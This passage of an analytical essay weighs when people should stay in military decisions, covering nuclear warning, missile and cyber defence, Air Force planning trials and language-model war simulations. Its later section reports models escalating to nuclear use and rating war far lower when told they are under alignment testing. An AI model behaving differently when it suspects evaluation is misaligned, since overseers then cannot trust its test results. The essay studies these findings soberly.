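Nuclear decisions are the hardest test for this view because they allow so little time. A missile from a silo in Russia takes about half an hour to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast may take 10 to 15 minutes. Once sensors have detected the launch and officers have assessed it, a president might have less than ten minutes to respond before the missiles land. In some ways nuclear decisions are also the easiest test, because almost everyone agrees that a machine should not start a nuclear war.

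On 16 November 2024, at a meeting in Lima, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". It was the first such statement by the leaders of the United States and China, but it did not define human control or include a way to verify it. Russia was not a party. Biden left office two months later, and statements like this do not bind a successor.

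The wording also covers only the decision to use the weapons. Both countries could keep their promise and still let an AI system collect the satellite data, judge that an attack was under way, and recommend a response, leaving a leader four minutes to say yes or no. The Biden administration had gone further in its 2022 nuclear policy review, promising to keep a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision. Britain and France made a similar commitment that year.

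The difference between informing a decision and making it mattered on 26 September 1983. Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet early-warning centre when the satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, then four more. The computers rated the warning as highly reliable. Petrov could not launch missiles himself, but he had to assess the warning and tell his superiors, who would have had only minutes to advise the Soviet leadership.

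He told them it was a false alarm. An American first strike would probably have used hundreds of missiles, not five, and he knew the satellite system was new and did not fully trust it. It later turned out that the satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for missile launches.

Petrov used knowledge that was not in the warning, namely what a sensible enemy would do, which is a good example of Boyd's orientation. A machine that passed on every warning rated highly reliable would have reported an attack. But this is one case, and the outcome was partly luck. Petrov later suggested that colleagues trained simply to follow orders might have acted differently. After this case, software could also include a rule that five missiles are an unlikely first strike.

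A calculation with made-up numbers gives a more general reason for waiting. Suppose an early-warning system raises a convincing false alarm once every five years, and a real surprise attack happens on average once in 1,000 years. An alarm is then 200 times as likely to be false as real. Now suppose a separate radar always confirms a real attack, but confirms a false alarm only one time in a hundred. If the radar confirms the alarm, it is still twice as likely to be false as real, so the chance of a real attack is one in three. If another separate, equally good check also confirms it, the chance rises to 98%.

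Even 98% may be too low. The threshold rule from air defence, *F* / (*F* + *M*), can be applied here, with *F* as the harm from launching at a false alarm and *M* as the extra harm from waiting if the attack is real. If *F* is 1,000 times *M*, a leader should launch only if the probability that the attack is real is above 99.9%.

The size of *M* depends mainly on whether a country can still retaliate after being hit. The United States keeps many of its warheads on submarines that an enemy can't easily find. A president who waits may lose the silos but can still retaliate, and the enemy knows it. Waiting therefore does far less harm than a false launch would. A country with a few dozen missiles at known bases is under more pressure to launch quickly, because it may lose them all if it waits. If AI one day makes submarines easy to find, the larger powers will face the same pressure.

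AI could also give leaders more time to decide. If software confirms or dismisses a warning in one minute instead of four, the president gains three minutes to think. The danger is that a government might instead launch three minutes sooner.

### Whether a rival would cheat

People who think humans must leave the decision cycle will reply that a rival may promise human control and then remove it. Checking would be hard, because orders alone can decide whether a drone like the Altius waits for permission. If a software setting controls this instead, an army could show inspectors the version that waits for approval and install the other one after they leave. Inspectors would need access to the code and a way to confirm that the weapons were running it. Turkey has already said that nothing in the UN text should require states to share source code or training data, and other arms producers are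 unlikely to be more willing to share them.

Governments may struggle to verify their own compliance. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, published a survey of officials on ten Pentagon AI projects. The survey covered a 2021 memo on responsible AI, not Directive 3000.09. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that most of the teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the memo. But four of the ten officials said their project's requirements did not match it, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after it entered service. The Pentagon office that teaches people about the guidelines had filled only three of its ten authorised posts.

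Rules would be easier to enforce if they covered features that investigators can inspect. Investigators who recover a drone after an attack can check whether it has a radio link for an operator, and may be able to find out whether it was trained to recognise human figures. Such evidence would be more useful for enforcing the ICRC's proposed ban on targeting people than for enforcing a general duty of human control. It would come too late for the first victims but might deter later attacks.

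States also don't need perfect verification if they can respond to cheating in time. A side that keeps people in the loop could develop automatic modes and leave them switched off. But its rival can see these preparations and might reasonably conclude that the pledge to keep people in the loop was worthless.

### When slowness costs little

A pledge to keep a person in the decision doesn't depend on trust if each side would want to keep it anyway. A government can test this by assuming that its rival has already cheated, then comparing what it would lose by waiting for a person with the harm from machine mistakes that the person would prevent. If the loss from waiting is smaller, the government should keep the person in the decision, whatever the rival does.

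Strikes on bridges and factories easily pass this test, since an hour's delay rarely matters and a mistaken strike can kill many civilians. The decision to start a war also passes, unless an enemy attack is imminent. So do many strikes like the one on Summers's compound, because if the commander gets away, the coalition can probably look for him again, but it may not get a second chance with the local leader.

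A country whose nuclear forces can survive a first strike can let people decide whether to retaliate. The United States could do this even if China did not. It would still benefit from China's restraint, because a Chinese machine could make a disastrous mistake.

A gun that defends a ship fails the test because a few seconds' delay can sink the ship, and the area where the gun might hit the wrong thing is small. States would abandon any treaty that required individual approval for such guns after the first serious attack. Cyber defence probably fails as well when an intruder can do damage within seconds and a mistaken response only disconnects a server for an hour.

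The difficult cases are in between. A rocket launcher that moves every 30 minutes may escape while an officer checks whether it is beside a school, and may then kill people elsewhere. An army will probably keep requiring the check if one launcher in ten escapes this way, but it will be tempted to drop the requirement if nine in ten do, especially if it believes the other side already has. In such cases, restraint depends on trust that the other side will show it too, or on commanders who value the lives the check protects enough to let launchers escape.

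Governments can move some decisions out of this middle group by making delay less dangerous. An air force that keeps all its aircraft at one base has to react to the first warning, but if it spreads them among six bases with shelters, it can wait to find out what is happening. Similarly, the warship in the strait had five minutes because its radar detected the drones 15 kilometres away. The drones flew at 50 metres per second, so a second ship with a radar, stationed 30 kilometres farther out, would give the captain another ten minutes. Against a cruise missile flying six times as fast, she would gain only 100 seconds, and the guns would probably have to stay on automatic.

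## Where human delay decides the outcome

The human step is the bottleneck in some military tasks, but in others something slower than the commander often holds up the attack. The arguments for taking people out of the decision cycle and for enhancing them both assume that the human step is the bottleneck.

Suppose a targeting cycle takes 60 minutes, including 10 for a person to approve the strike. If software cuts the other 50 minutes to 1, the cycle takes 11 minutes, making it more than five times as fast, and human approval becomes the bottleneck. Making the software another 60 times faster would save only 59 seconds, and no further gain in machine speed could bring the cycle below 10 minutes. Cutting the approval time by 20%, to 8 minutes, would shorten the cycle to 9 minutes even if the software still took 1 minute.

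Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. If people take *h* minutes and machines speed up the remaining *m* minutes by a factor of *k*, the cycle takes *h* + *m*/*k* minutes, which is never less than *h* minutes, however large *k* gets.

Human approval takes up a smaller share of the cycle when an aircraft has to fly to the target. Suppose the flight took 30 of the original 50 minutes. Software can cut only the other 20. If it cuts them to 1, the cycle takes 41 minutes, including 10 for human approval. The faster person brings this to 39 minutes, and removing the person brings it to 31. Human approval took up 91% of the 11-minute cycle but takes up only 24% of the 41-minute one.

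If an aircraft needs two hours on the ground between strikes to refuel and rearm, an officer who takes 10 minutes of that time to approve the next target delays nothing. The 10 minutes matter only if the target appears when the aircraft is ready to go and can escape or do harm before the officer approves the strike.

### Close-in missile defence

The Sizzler, a Russian anti-ship missile, finishes its flight at three times the speed of sound, about 20 feet above the sea. It covers the last 10 miles in just over 20 seconds, according to RANE (2008). Isegoria's *They both fly low and move fast* quotes the US Navy as saying that some low-flying missiles can hit a ship as little as 10 seconds after crossing its radar horizon. Ballistic missiles descend from high altitude and give a ship several minutes.

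Human reaction time alone fits within 10 seconds. People usually need at least about one second to notice a cue and move, according to *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology*, a stock-market study by Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2012). A chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds just to realise that her king is in checkmate. But a warship's crew also has to identify the object and tell the officer authorised to fire, and the shells or interceptors then need time to reach it.

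In 1987 the crew of the USS Stark had two minutes to respond to an Iraqi jet's attack, which was not enough. According to a timeline from Station HYPO, a naval history site, the crew missed the jet's turn towards the ship. A lookout then saw the jet launch a missile but mistook it for a distant object on the water. With a minute left, an officer had the ship's Phalanx gun put on standby. The lookout then reported an incoming missile, but nobody told that officer, and the missile hit seconds later. Faster judgement would hardly have helped, because the officer didn't have the information needed to decide.

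Prepared crews do better. According to Task & Purpose, the crew of the USS Carney, fighting Houthi missiles and drones near Yemen, had seconds to detect a missile and decide how to engage it. But when a missile gets past a ship's other defences, the ship's close-range gun has to work automatically. Lendon reports in *A Houthi missile was just seconds from hitting a US warship* that a Phalanx gun on the USS Gravely stopped a missile about a mile from the ship, a distance that a missile travelling at 300 metres per second covers in a little over five seconds.

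People also get slower and less accurate while they wait. Herr describes an Air Force study in which people watched aircraft icons on a screen. Their accuracy fell by about 5% with each further 10 minutes, and after 40 minutes they were performing at 85%. A sailor may watch for hours before a missile appears, so the most important human decision is when to switch the gun to automatic.

### Air combat

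In August 2020 DARPA staged simulated dogfights between an AI agent and an experienced F-16 pilot, call sign "Banger". The agent, from a small company, Heron Systems, won 5–0, according to DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020). Pressman (2020) reported in *An F-16 pilot took on A.I. in a dogfight. Here's who won* that the agent needed under two minutes.

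Speed was only one of the AI agent's advantages. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial* reports that the agent could adjust its flying at the "nanosecond level", but could also ignore training rules that pilots follow, such as not passing within 500 feet of another aircraft. C4ISRNET (2020) adds that it had perfect information. Banger never hit the agent, but he lasted longer each round as he dropped the usual rules and studied its methods, so his habits had probably put him at a disadvantage too. Rerunning the trial with a one-second delay before each of the agent's adjustments would show how much of its advantage came from speed.

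In September 2023 an AI flew a real aircraft, a modified F-16 called the X-62A, against an F-16 flown by a person. DefenseScoop (2024) reports that the two came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they were 1.1 seconds from colliding, about as long as a person needs to notice something and react.

Progress has been quicker than the programme's manager, Dan Javorsek, expected. In 2020 he thought it would take about ten years to get even a perfect system into a combat fighter. By July 2026, according to DARPA (2026), AI was flying standard F-16s fitted with an added kit, while a pilot in the cockpit watched and could take over with a switch. These are still test aircraft. But Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports that the X-62 made 27 AI-controlled intercepts of a real jet using its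 own sensor, so the AI relied less on the kind of perfect information available in 2020.

Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* reports that mock dogfights are now routine for AI and that the next step is combat beyond visual range. Human delay matters less at that range. In a hypothetical case, two jets that start 100 kilometres apart and close at 600 metres per second have nearly three minutes before they meet. A pilot can approve a missile shot in that time while software flies the jet.

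The Swedish company Saab has tried roughly this division. Breaking Defense reports that in three test flights for combat beyond visual range, an AI tool manoeuvred a Gripen E fighter and told the pilot when to fire. Brigadier General James Valpiani, who managed DARPA's F-16 tests, says "many hard questions remain" about how far anyone can trust AI in this kind of fight.

### Cyber defence

Human delay should matter most in cyberattacks, where no weapon has to travel to its target, and figures published in 2026 partly support this. In many ransomware attacks, one criminal group breaks in and hands its access to a second, which does the damage. According to *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), a summary of the intrusions that Google's Mandiant consultants investigated, the median time between break-in and hand-off fell from more than 8 hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The first group now often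 installs the second group's tools while breaking in.

In 2022, an analyst could have left a minor alert for an hour or more and still acted before the hand-off. Nobody can read an alert, judge it and disconnect a computer in 22 seconds, so a defender who wants to act before the hand-off has to rely on software.

Kutscher also estimates that the mean time to exploit a software flaw has dropped to minus 7 days, meaning that attackers on average use the flaw a week before its maker releases a patch. The tracker behind The Cipher Brief's forecast of one minute by 2028 counts from disclosure instead, which helps explain why its figures are still positive. StackHawk (2026), a security company's blog, warns that figures for 2026 cover only part of the year.

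Approving repairs faster won't keep out attackers who arrive before the repair exists, but it does help with flaws that they start using after its release. According to Google data cited by StackHawk, 12% of these flaws come under attack within a day of the release, 29% within a week and 56% within a month. An organisation that takes a month instead of a day to approve repairs therefore leaves itself open to attacks on more than four times as many of these flaws. Rapid7 (2026) counted 146 serious new flaws that attackers used in 2025, up from 71 the year before.

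But intruders also went unnoticed for a median of 14 days, up from 11 a year earlier, and for 122 days in espionage cases. Ten minutes of human approval would add 0.05% to a 14-day delay. For those victims, the main delay was in noticing the intruder, and Kutscher still blames most successful intrusions on basic human and organisational failures. However, his data are from 2025, and AI has since become much better at attacking. The Cipher Brief mentions Anthropic's Mythos, a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws with little or no human input.

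### Moving targets, campaigns and politics

In the Second World War, photographing a target and assembling a file on it could take weeks or months, according to *Iran war shows how AI speeds up military 'kill chains'*, a CNA commentary by two academics. That was fast enough for attacking factories. But in 1991 Iraqi crews fired Scud missiles from mobile launchers and drove away, and a launcher could be miles off by the time US radar had located it. Armed Predator drones, which the United States began using after the September 2001 attacks, solved part of the problem because the aircraft that watched the target could also fire at it.

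Drones made human delay matter more by removing the flight time. Suppose a launcher stays in one place for 30 minutes and a sensor finds it at a random moment in that period. Software needs 1 minute to prepare the strike, and human approval takes 10. If the nearest aircraft is 30 minutes away, the strike comes too late with or without the approval step. If a drone overhead can hit the launcher in 1 minute, removing the approval step cuts the whole process from 12 minutes to 2 and raises the share of launchers hit before they move from 60% to 93%.

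These figures are invented, and real ones are hard to find. Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, has said that AI tools can finish work in seconds that used to take hours or even days. He was talking about sifting data, so his remark isn't evidence of how long officers then spend on approval.

Human delay matters much less in campaign planning. In the Air Force trial described earlier, software saved planners about 18 minutes on one task. If a division then needs four days to move its troops, fuel and ammunition, 18 minutes is 0.3% of that time. The saving is more useful to a staff that must redo its plan many times a day, or that uses the time to compare more options.

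Governments normally have days or longer to make political decisions, and they spend much of that time consulting allies and other governments. The main exception is when they receive warning of a nuclear attack.

In this table, an asterisk marks a rough estimate.

| Task | Time available | Time people need | Does human delay decide the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close-in missile defence | 10 to 20 seconds for a fast, low missile | 1 second to react; tens of seconds for a crew to identify and decide* | Yes, unless the crew has switched to automatic in advance |
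| Dogfight within visual range | About a second at the closest point | About a second to react | Often, in the flying |
| Air combat beyond visual range | A few minutes* | Tens of seconds* | Seldom, if software does the flying |
| Stopping a network intruder | 22 seconds before the hand-off | Several minutes* | Yes, if the defender has noticed the intruder |
| Repairing a known software flaw | From less than a day to more than a month | Hours to weeks* | Often, if a repair exists |
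| Strike on a mobile launcher | Up to 30 minutes* | 10 minutes* | Yes, if a weapon is already close |
| Campaign planning | Days to weeks* | Hours to days* | Seldom, because movement and supply take longer |
| Political decision | Days to months* | Hours to weeks* | Seldom, apart from nuclear warning |

### Machines reacting to machines

The time available also depends on whether the enemy automates too. White compared the "flash war" he fears to the Flash Crash of 2010, when trading programs reacted to one another.

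On 6 May 2010 an automated program set out to sell 75,000 E-Minis, contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. Mother Jones (2010) quotes the official investigation, which found that traders rapidly passed the same contracts back and forth in a "hot-potato" effect. The price fell by more than 5% in four and a half minutes. The blog Misunderstood Finance (2010) reprints the investigators' lessons, including a warning that heavy trading does not prove there are enough real buyers.

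At 2:45:28 p.m. the exchange's software paused trading in the contract for five seconds. Selling pressure eased, buyers returned and the price recovered, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. Yet the original program kept selling until 2:51. Five seconds gave people very little time to think, so the pause probably worked by interrupting the chain of automatic reactions.

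Much smaller crashes are common. Neil Johnson's group searched share prices from 2006 to 2011 for moves that lasted less than 1.5 seconds. A move counted if the price changed at least ten times in the same direction and by more than 0.8% overall. The group found 18,520 such moves, or roughly a dozen per trading day.

The pattern of these market moves changed at about the limit of human reactions, when crashes lasted less than 650 milliseconds and upward spikes less than 950. Johnson and colleagues argue that only machines are still trading at this speed. Very fast programs have to be simple, which leaves few strategies to choose from, so many programs make the same trade at once.

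Their model has *N* traders and 2^(*m*+1) possible strategies, where *m* is the number of recent price movements each trader remembers. When there are more strategies than traders, the traders' choices largely cancel out, and the typical price swing grows only with the square root of *N*. When there are fewer, it grows in proportion to *N*. With 10,000 traders, the typical swing is at most about 100 units if strategies outnumber traders, but at least 1,400 if each trader remembers only three movements, which leaves 16 strategies.

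Thousands of drones running the same software would also have few strategies, and might all attack the same decoy. In the model, adding traders who do the opposite of the crowd makes the crashes much smaller. An army could try something similar by buying software from several suppliers, but it would then have more systems to maintain and learn.

Later data make this explanation less certain. Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025), in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, applied almost the same definition to 100 heavily traded US shares and counted 526 events in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021. But 444 of the 2021 events happened in American Airlines shares on a single day, as traders who had bet against the shares rushed to buy them back, so the rise is weaker evidence of growing automation than it first appears.

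Henrichs and colleagues found that the gap between buying and selling prices widened before the typical event, and that the biggest jumps tended to follow small amounts of trading. They conclude that the main cause is a brief shortage of orders, though they do not rule out other causes. People can create such a shortage as easily as machines can, by cancelling their orders. The tiny crashes are real and far too quick for anyone to stop, but they aren't good evidence that machines trigger each other.

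### Why war has no trading halt

US exchanges stop all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again at 13%, except late in the afternoon. A 20% fall closes the market for the day. Trading in a single share pauses for five minutes if its price reaches the edge of a permitted band around its recent average and stays there for 15 seconds. In IFLR's *US market circuit breakers*, Stacey Cunningham of the New York Stock Exchange explains that the market-wide halts give investors time to absorb information and make decisions.

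A halt works because trades go through exchanges that can refuse them. It applies to everyone at the same moment, so nobody loses by being the first to stop.

Nobody runs a battlefield this way. If one side's weapons pause, the other's can keep firing, and a missile in flight cannot stop for 15 minutes. Both sides would also need a trigger they could see and trust. The S&P 500 is public, but armies hide their losses and dispute who fired first. They could still agree in peacetime that automated patrols will withdraw after any exchange of fire and wait for a human decision, but each side would have to trust the other's software to follow the agreement.

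War has a physical limit that markets lack, because a missile works only once and takes time to arrive, whereas traders can pass the same contract back and forth all afternoon. Two air-defence batteries that mistook each other's drones for an attack might empty their launchers within minutes and then have to wait for trucks to bring more missiles. This makes a "flash war" less likely between armies than between cyber forces, whose software can repeat an attack using almost no resources. But hundreds of people could die in those few minutes, and the governments would then have to decide what to do in far worse circumstances.

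### The missiles that were meant to replace dogfighting

Armed forces have wrongly assumed before that technology would make human skill unimportant. In the 1960s American planners expected radar and air-to-air missiles to end dogfights. Herr recounts that they largely stopped training pilots to dogfight and bought the F-4 fighter without an internal gun. In the first half of the air war over Vietnam, the Navy and the Air Force each lost one plane for every two they destroyed.

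The Air Force blamed its technology and spent money on better missiles and aircraft, while the Navy blamed its training and founded the school now known as TOPGUN. From 1970 to 1973 the Navy shot down more than 12 planes for each one it lost, but the Air Force did no better than before.

This was not a controlled experiment, since the two services flew different missions, and such ratios depend heavily on a few losses. A force with 24 victories and 2 losses would have a ratio of 12 to 1, but three more losses would lower it to about 5 to 1. Still, the large gap between the services is a good reason to keep a skill until its replacement has worked in combat.

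It is much weaker evidence that AI will fail to displace people. The missile replaced the gun and left the pilot to fly the aircraft, whereas AI takes over the flying. The Navy responded by training its pilots better, but Banger had already graduated from the Air Force's advanced course for fighter instructors when he lost 5–0. The planners of the 1960s were also more early than wrong, since missiles later took over most air-to-air combat.

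Herr told the story in 2015 to argue that people would keep their place in war. He expected the human brain to "substantially outperform" computers at the highest-level mental tasks in 2030, but computers already outperform people at some of them.

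## How machine decisions compare with human ones

On some planning tasks, software may already make fewer mistakes than officers do. If so, waiting for a person would lose time and make the decision worse. People who argue for taking humans out of the decision cycle assume instead that machines will make more mistakes than people but will be fast enough to make up for them.

### The Air Force's planning experiments

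The most direct evidence comes from the US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) experiments. Companies build planning software alongside the officers who might use it, and the Air Force compares the software's answers with those of human crews. The series began in Las Vegas in April 2025, according to AFCEA's *Air Force Accelerates Battlefield Decisions With Human-Machine Teaming*.

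In the summer of 2025, DASH 2 tested one narrow job, choosing the best available weapon for a target that somebody had already identified. Deb Henley, an Air Force public affairs official, reports in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* that the machines answered in under ten seconds and generated 30 times as many options as crews working without them. Two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. After two weeks of development, the software was about as accurate as the people.

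Major General Robert Claude later gave a more cautious account, saying that a staff had produced three plans in about 16 minutes, while the AI tools produced ten in about eight seconds. Militarnyi's *Artificial Intelligence Creates Battle Plans Faster Than Humans Can*, which reports his speech, describes the machines as roughly 400 times faster. That figure compares the time per plan, which fell from 320 seconds to 0.8. The total time fell by a factor of 120.

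Claude added that some of the machine plans were not viable because of subtle errors, such as choosing the wrong sensor for the weather. This is consistent with the official account, because software can be as accurate as people and still produce many bad plans. In one case, 70% of the software's recommendations were valid, though a single change to the algorithm would have raised this above 90%. At 70%, 90 out of 300 options would be invalid, and an officer may need much longer to find a subtle flaw in an option than the machine needed to produce it.

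DASH 3, held in autumn 2025, set a harder task. Crews from the United States, Canada and Britain had to work out whole courses of action, including routes, fuel, timing and supporting aircraft. As noted earlier, people took about 19 minutes and software less than one. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that 48% of the human options were viable and tactically valid, compared with 97% of the best machine's.

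The comparison favours the machines because it sets the best tool against typical human performance. Picking the best of several scores inflates the result even when all the tools are equally good. If seven tools each produced a viable plan 80% of the time in the long run, and each submitted 30 plans, the highest of the seven scores would average about 90%. Henley does not give the other tools' scores or the best crew's.

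The Air Force itself judged which plans were viable. Its official account does not identify the judges, give their criteria or specify whether they knew which plans came from machines. These omissions matter because the Air Force is developing these tools and has reason to hope they work.

The weather was also partly artificial, because the simulation could not fully include it and people added its effects by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. Claude's example of a machine error in DASH 2 was a sensor that did not suit the weather, so DASH 3 may have tested a known weakness too lightly.

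Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, described other caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*. The organisers deliberately gave people unfamiliar problems and put them under stress. Most had trained for air operations, but the problems also involved ships, space and electronic warfare. One airman had only two years' training. The participants worked with unclassified substitutes for the networks they knew.

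People and machines received the same briefing of about 20 pages. The people often forgot or misremembered parts of it under pressure. The company behind the 97% score had reformatted the data and translated the written material for its software, so some of the machine's success came from people who had time to prepare.

The result still has some value despite these conditions. In war, too, tired people face problems they haven't trained for, and software that stays accurate when a staff is overwhelmed would be very useful. The gap is probably too large to be explained by lucky selection, so the best tool seems to have planned better than the crews, under conditions that suited it. But generating courses of action is one of 13 steps in the Air Force's process for producing an executable plan, and Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use.

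### The 2026 rounds

In May 2026 the Air Force connected tools for recommending what to do about a target, choosing a weapon, and planning the support it would need. In *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026), Captain Adam Sochia says his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking a week earlier, but could complete five or six with the software.

That is a large gain, but his team had also practised for a week while developers sat behind the operators and changed the tools in response to their comments. Comparison with a second team that practised for a week without the software would have shown how much of the gain came from the software. Ohlund said in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* that the analysis was still under way, and he spoke only of "initial trends".

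The Air Force announced the results of another round on 8 September (Edwards, 2026, *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*). The official account (Henley, *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*) gives no figures comparing people with machines. Crews had to cope with rules of engagement that changed during the exercise, and Ohlund said the experiments were moving towards ambiguous problems with "no perfect answer".

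Such problems are closer to real command but harder to score. If one plan saves ten aircraft and another reaches the target a day sooner, two good officers may disagree about which is better. The Air Force could ask several experienced commanders to rank the plans without telling them who or what wrote each one.

### Language models in simulated crises

In the DASH experiments, someone had already decided to attack or defend something. Other researchers have asked language models whether to escalate a conflict in the first place.

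*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reviews two early studies, both from 2024. Rivera and colleagues put language models in charge of invented nations. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly and without a reliable pattern, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and changes to the scenario altered the models' answers. The models are now obsolete, but Lamparth's group gave people and models the same problem, which later researchers have mostly not done.

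Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran a longer simulation in which Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed states in 21 games. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announced intention. The choices ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and both sides moved at the same time. Occasionally the simulation replaced a choice with a more violent one to imitate an accident.

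At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. Models reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases a simulated accident escalated an extreme action by GPT-5.2 to that level. Threats rarely worked, since opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear actions. In about 650 moves, no model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

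GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Against the other models, it lost every open-ended game but won 75% of those with a deadline. Someone who tested it only in open-ended games would have called it cautious, perhaps too cautious, but real crises often have deadlines.

Payne calls the scenarios "deliberately artificial". The states were fictional, the models competed for territory, and some instructions included a warning that an opportunity might not come again. No humans played, so the games can't show whether people would have done better. People might also use nuclear weapons more freely in a game than in real life.

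Jensen's group, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, found far less nuclear use. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, about half on escalation and the rest on arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. Eight American and Chinese models answered each version of each question five times, giving about 380,000 responses. In the escalation scenarios, each model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its responses and threatened to use them in 8% to 22%.

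The two results, 95% and under 2%, differ partly because Payne counted games, while Jensen and colleagues counted single answers. Payne's games had two players and lasted nearly 16 turns on average, so an average game included about 31 decisions. If every decision carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, about 47% of games (1 − 0.98<sup>31</sup>) would include it. The rest of the difference is probably because each side reacted to the other's last move, and a player who held back could lose.

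The models often gave different answers when asked the same question again, which is a more worrying result for anyone who wants advice from them. All five answers matched for only 43% of the escalation questions, from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini. For 24% of the questions, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A staff officer who asked once would not see the inconsistency. Asking five times takes little effort and would reveal it, but consistency does not make an answer safe, since Gemini was the most consistent model and also chose nuclear use most often.

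The models' answers also depended on which country they were advising. They chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of responses when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Some of this difference may be sensible, since countries have different nuclear doctrines. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, and they point out that experts may disagree sharply too.

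Small changes in wording can matter even more. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) gave nine models a game in which launching a nuclear weapon guaranteed victory and the enemy could not retaliate. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of English runs and no Japanese runs when its side was already winning. Telling it to reason in English raised the rate to 93%, while telling it to reason in Japanese, with the rest of the prompt still in English, brought it down to 37%. Five of the other models launched in most runs regardless of language.

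The scenario leaves out almost every reason not to launch. In the prompt, the models' leaders expect them to win, and there is no mention of civilians. The results are therefore poor evidence of what a model would recommend in a real crisis, but much better evidence that an instruction with no military content can change the recommendation.

*Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026) raises a problem for all these simulations, because models may answer differently when told they are being tested. Twenty models, including recent ones such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, rated their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100 in scenarios that varied the chance of success, public support, casualties and economic cost. In half of the 12,800 trials, an extra sentence told the model that this was a test of its alignment with human values. With that sentence,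 the average rating fell from 21 to 7, and every model became less willing to start a war.

The sentence also changed which factor most influenced the models' decisions. Without it, the chance of success had the largest influence on 17 of the 20 models. With it, civilian casualties had the largest influence on 12. This happened mainly because the models gave less weight to success and public support, not because they all gave more weight to civilians.

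A model that recognises a test may therefore look more peaceful than it would be in use. A test could also make a model look more aggressive. Several models refused to answer when Touchent asked directly about a nuclear strike, so Touchent presented the decision as a move in a board game, and models may launch more readily in a game than in a real crisis. A military could reduce the problem by testing models inside its ordinary planning software, with realistic reports and no sign that the session is an exercise.

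### Forecasting

Commanders constantly have to judge how likely events are, such as a neighbouring country closing its airspace or a government falling. Forecasting contests test a civilian version of this skill and are easier to score than crisis simulations because the predicted events either happen or don't.

Metaculus, a forecasting website, regularly sets a team of ten professional forecasters against a team of the ten best bots. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the professionals led by only 0.26 points per question in summer 2026. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that big about 94% of the time. The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026.

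Four professionals still did slightly better than the best individual bot. Choosing good software also mattered a lot. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points, and an army that buys forecasting software before a war may not know which products will be among the ten best.

Other contests have had similar results. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, reports that several AI systems were statistically level with superforecasters, people with exceptional records of accurate prediction. One system ranked slightly ahead of them on questions from prediction markets, which often concern novel, one-off events. However, the superforecasters last made predictions in 2024, so the institute had to extrapolate to compare them with current systems. In September an AI for the first time won the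 Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

These results weaken the claim that only people can handle uncertainty. Modern forecasting bots read the news and reason about unfamiliar events much as human forecasters do, but far faster. An intelligence staff that ignored these bots would probably forecast worse.

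But few contest questions involve an enemy who is trying to fool the forecasters. A general who expects the other side to use bots can plant false reports, move empty trucks or keep real preparations off the internet. Contest organizers also choose the questions in advance, while a staff in a war may fail because nobody thought to ask whether the enemy would attack through the forest.

### Whether a person and a machine beat either alone

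In the best-known test of human-machine teaming, a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone found that people with AI did better than people alone. But on average the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better by itself, contrary to what supporters of teaming expect. Combining the two tended to improve on the better one's results when that was the person, and to worsen them when it was the AI. Combinations also did worse at making decisions than at creating content such as text.

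This counts against teaming in tasks like the one in DASH 3. If the best software is much better than the crew, the crew's edits may make the software's plans worse as well as delay them. The crew may still improve the plans if it has information the software lacks, such as a report that a bridge on the route collapsed last night.

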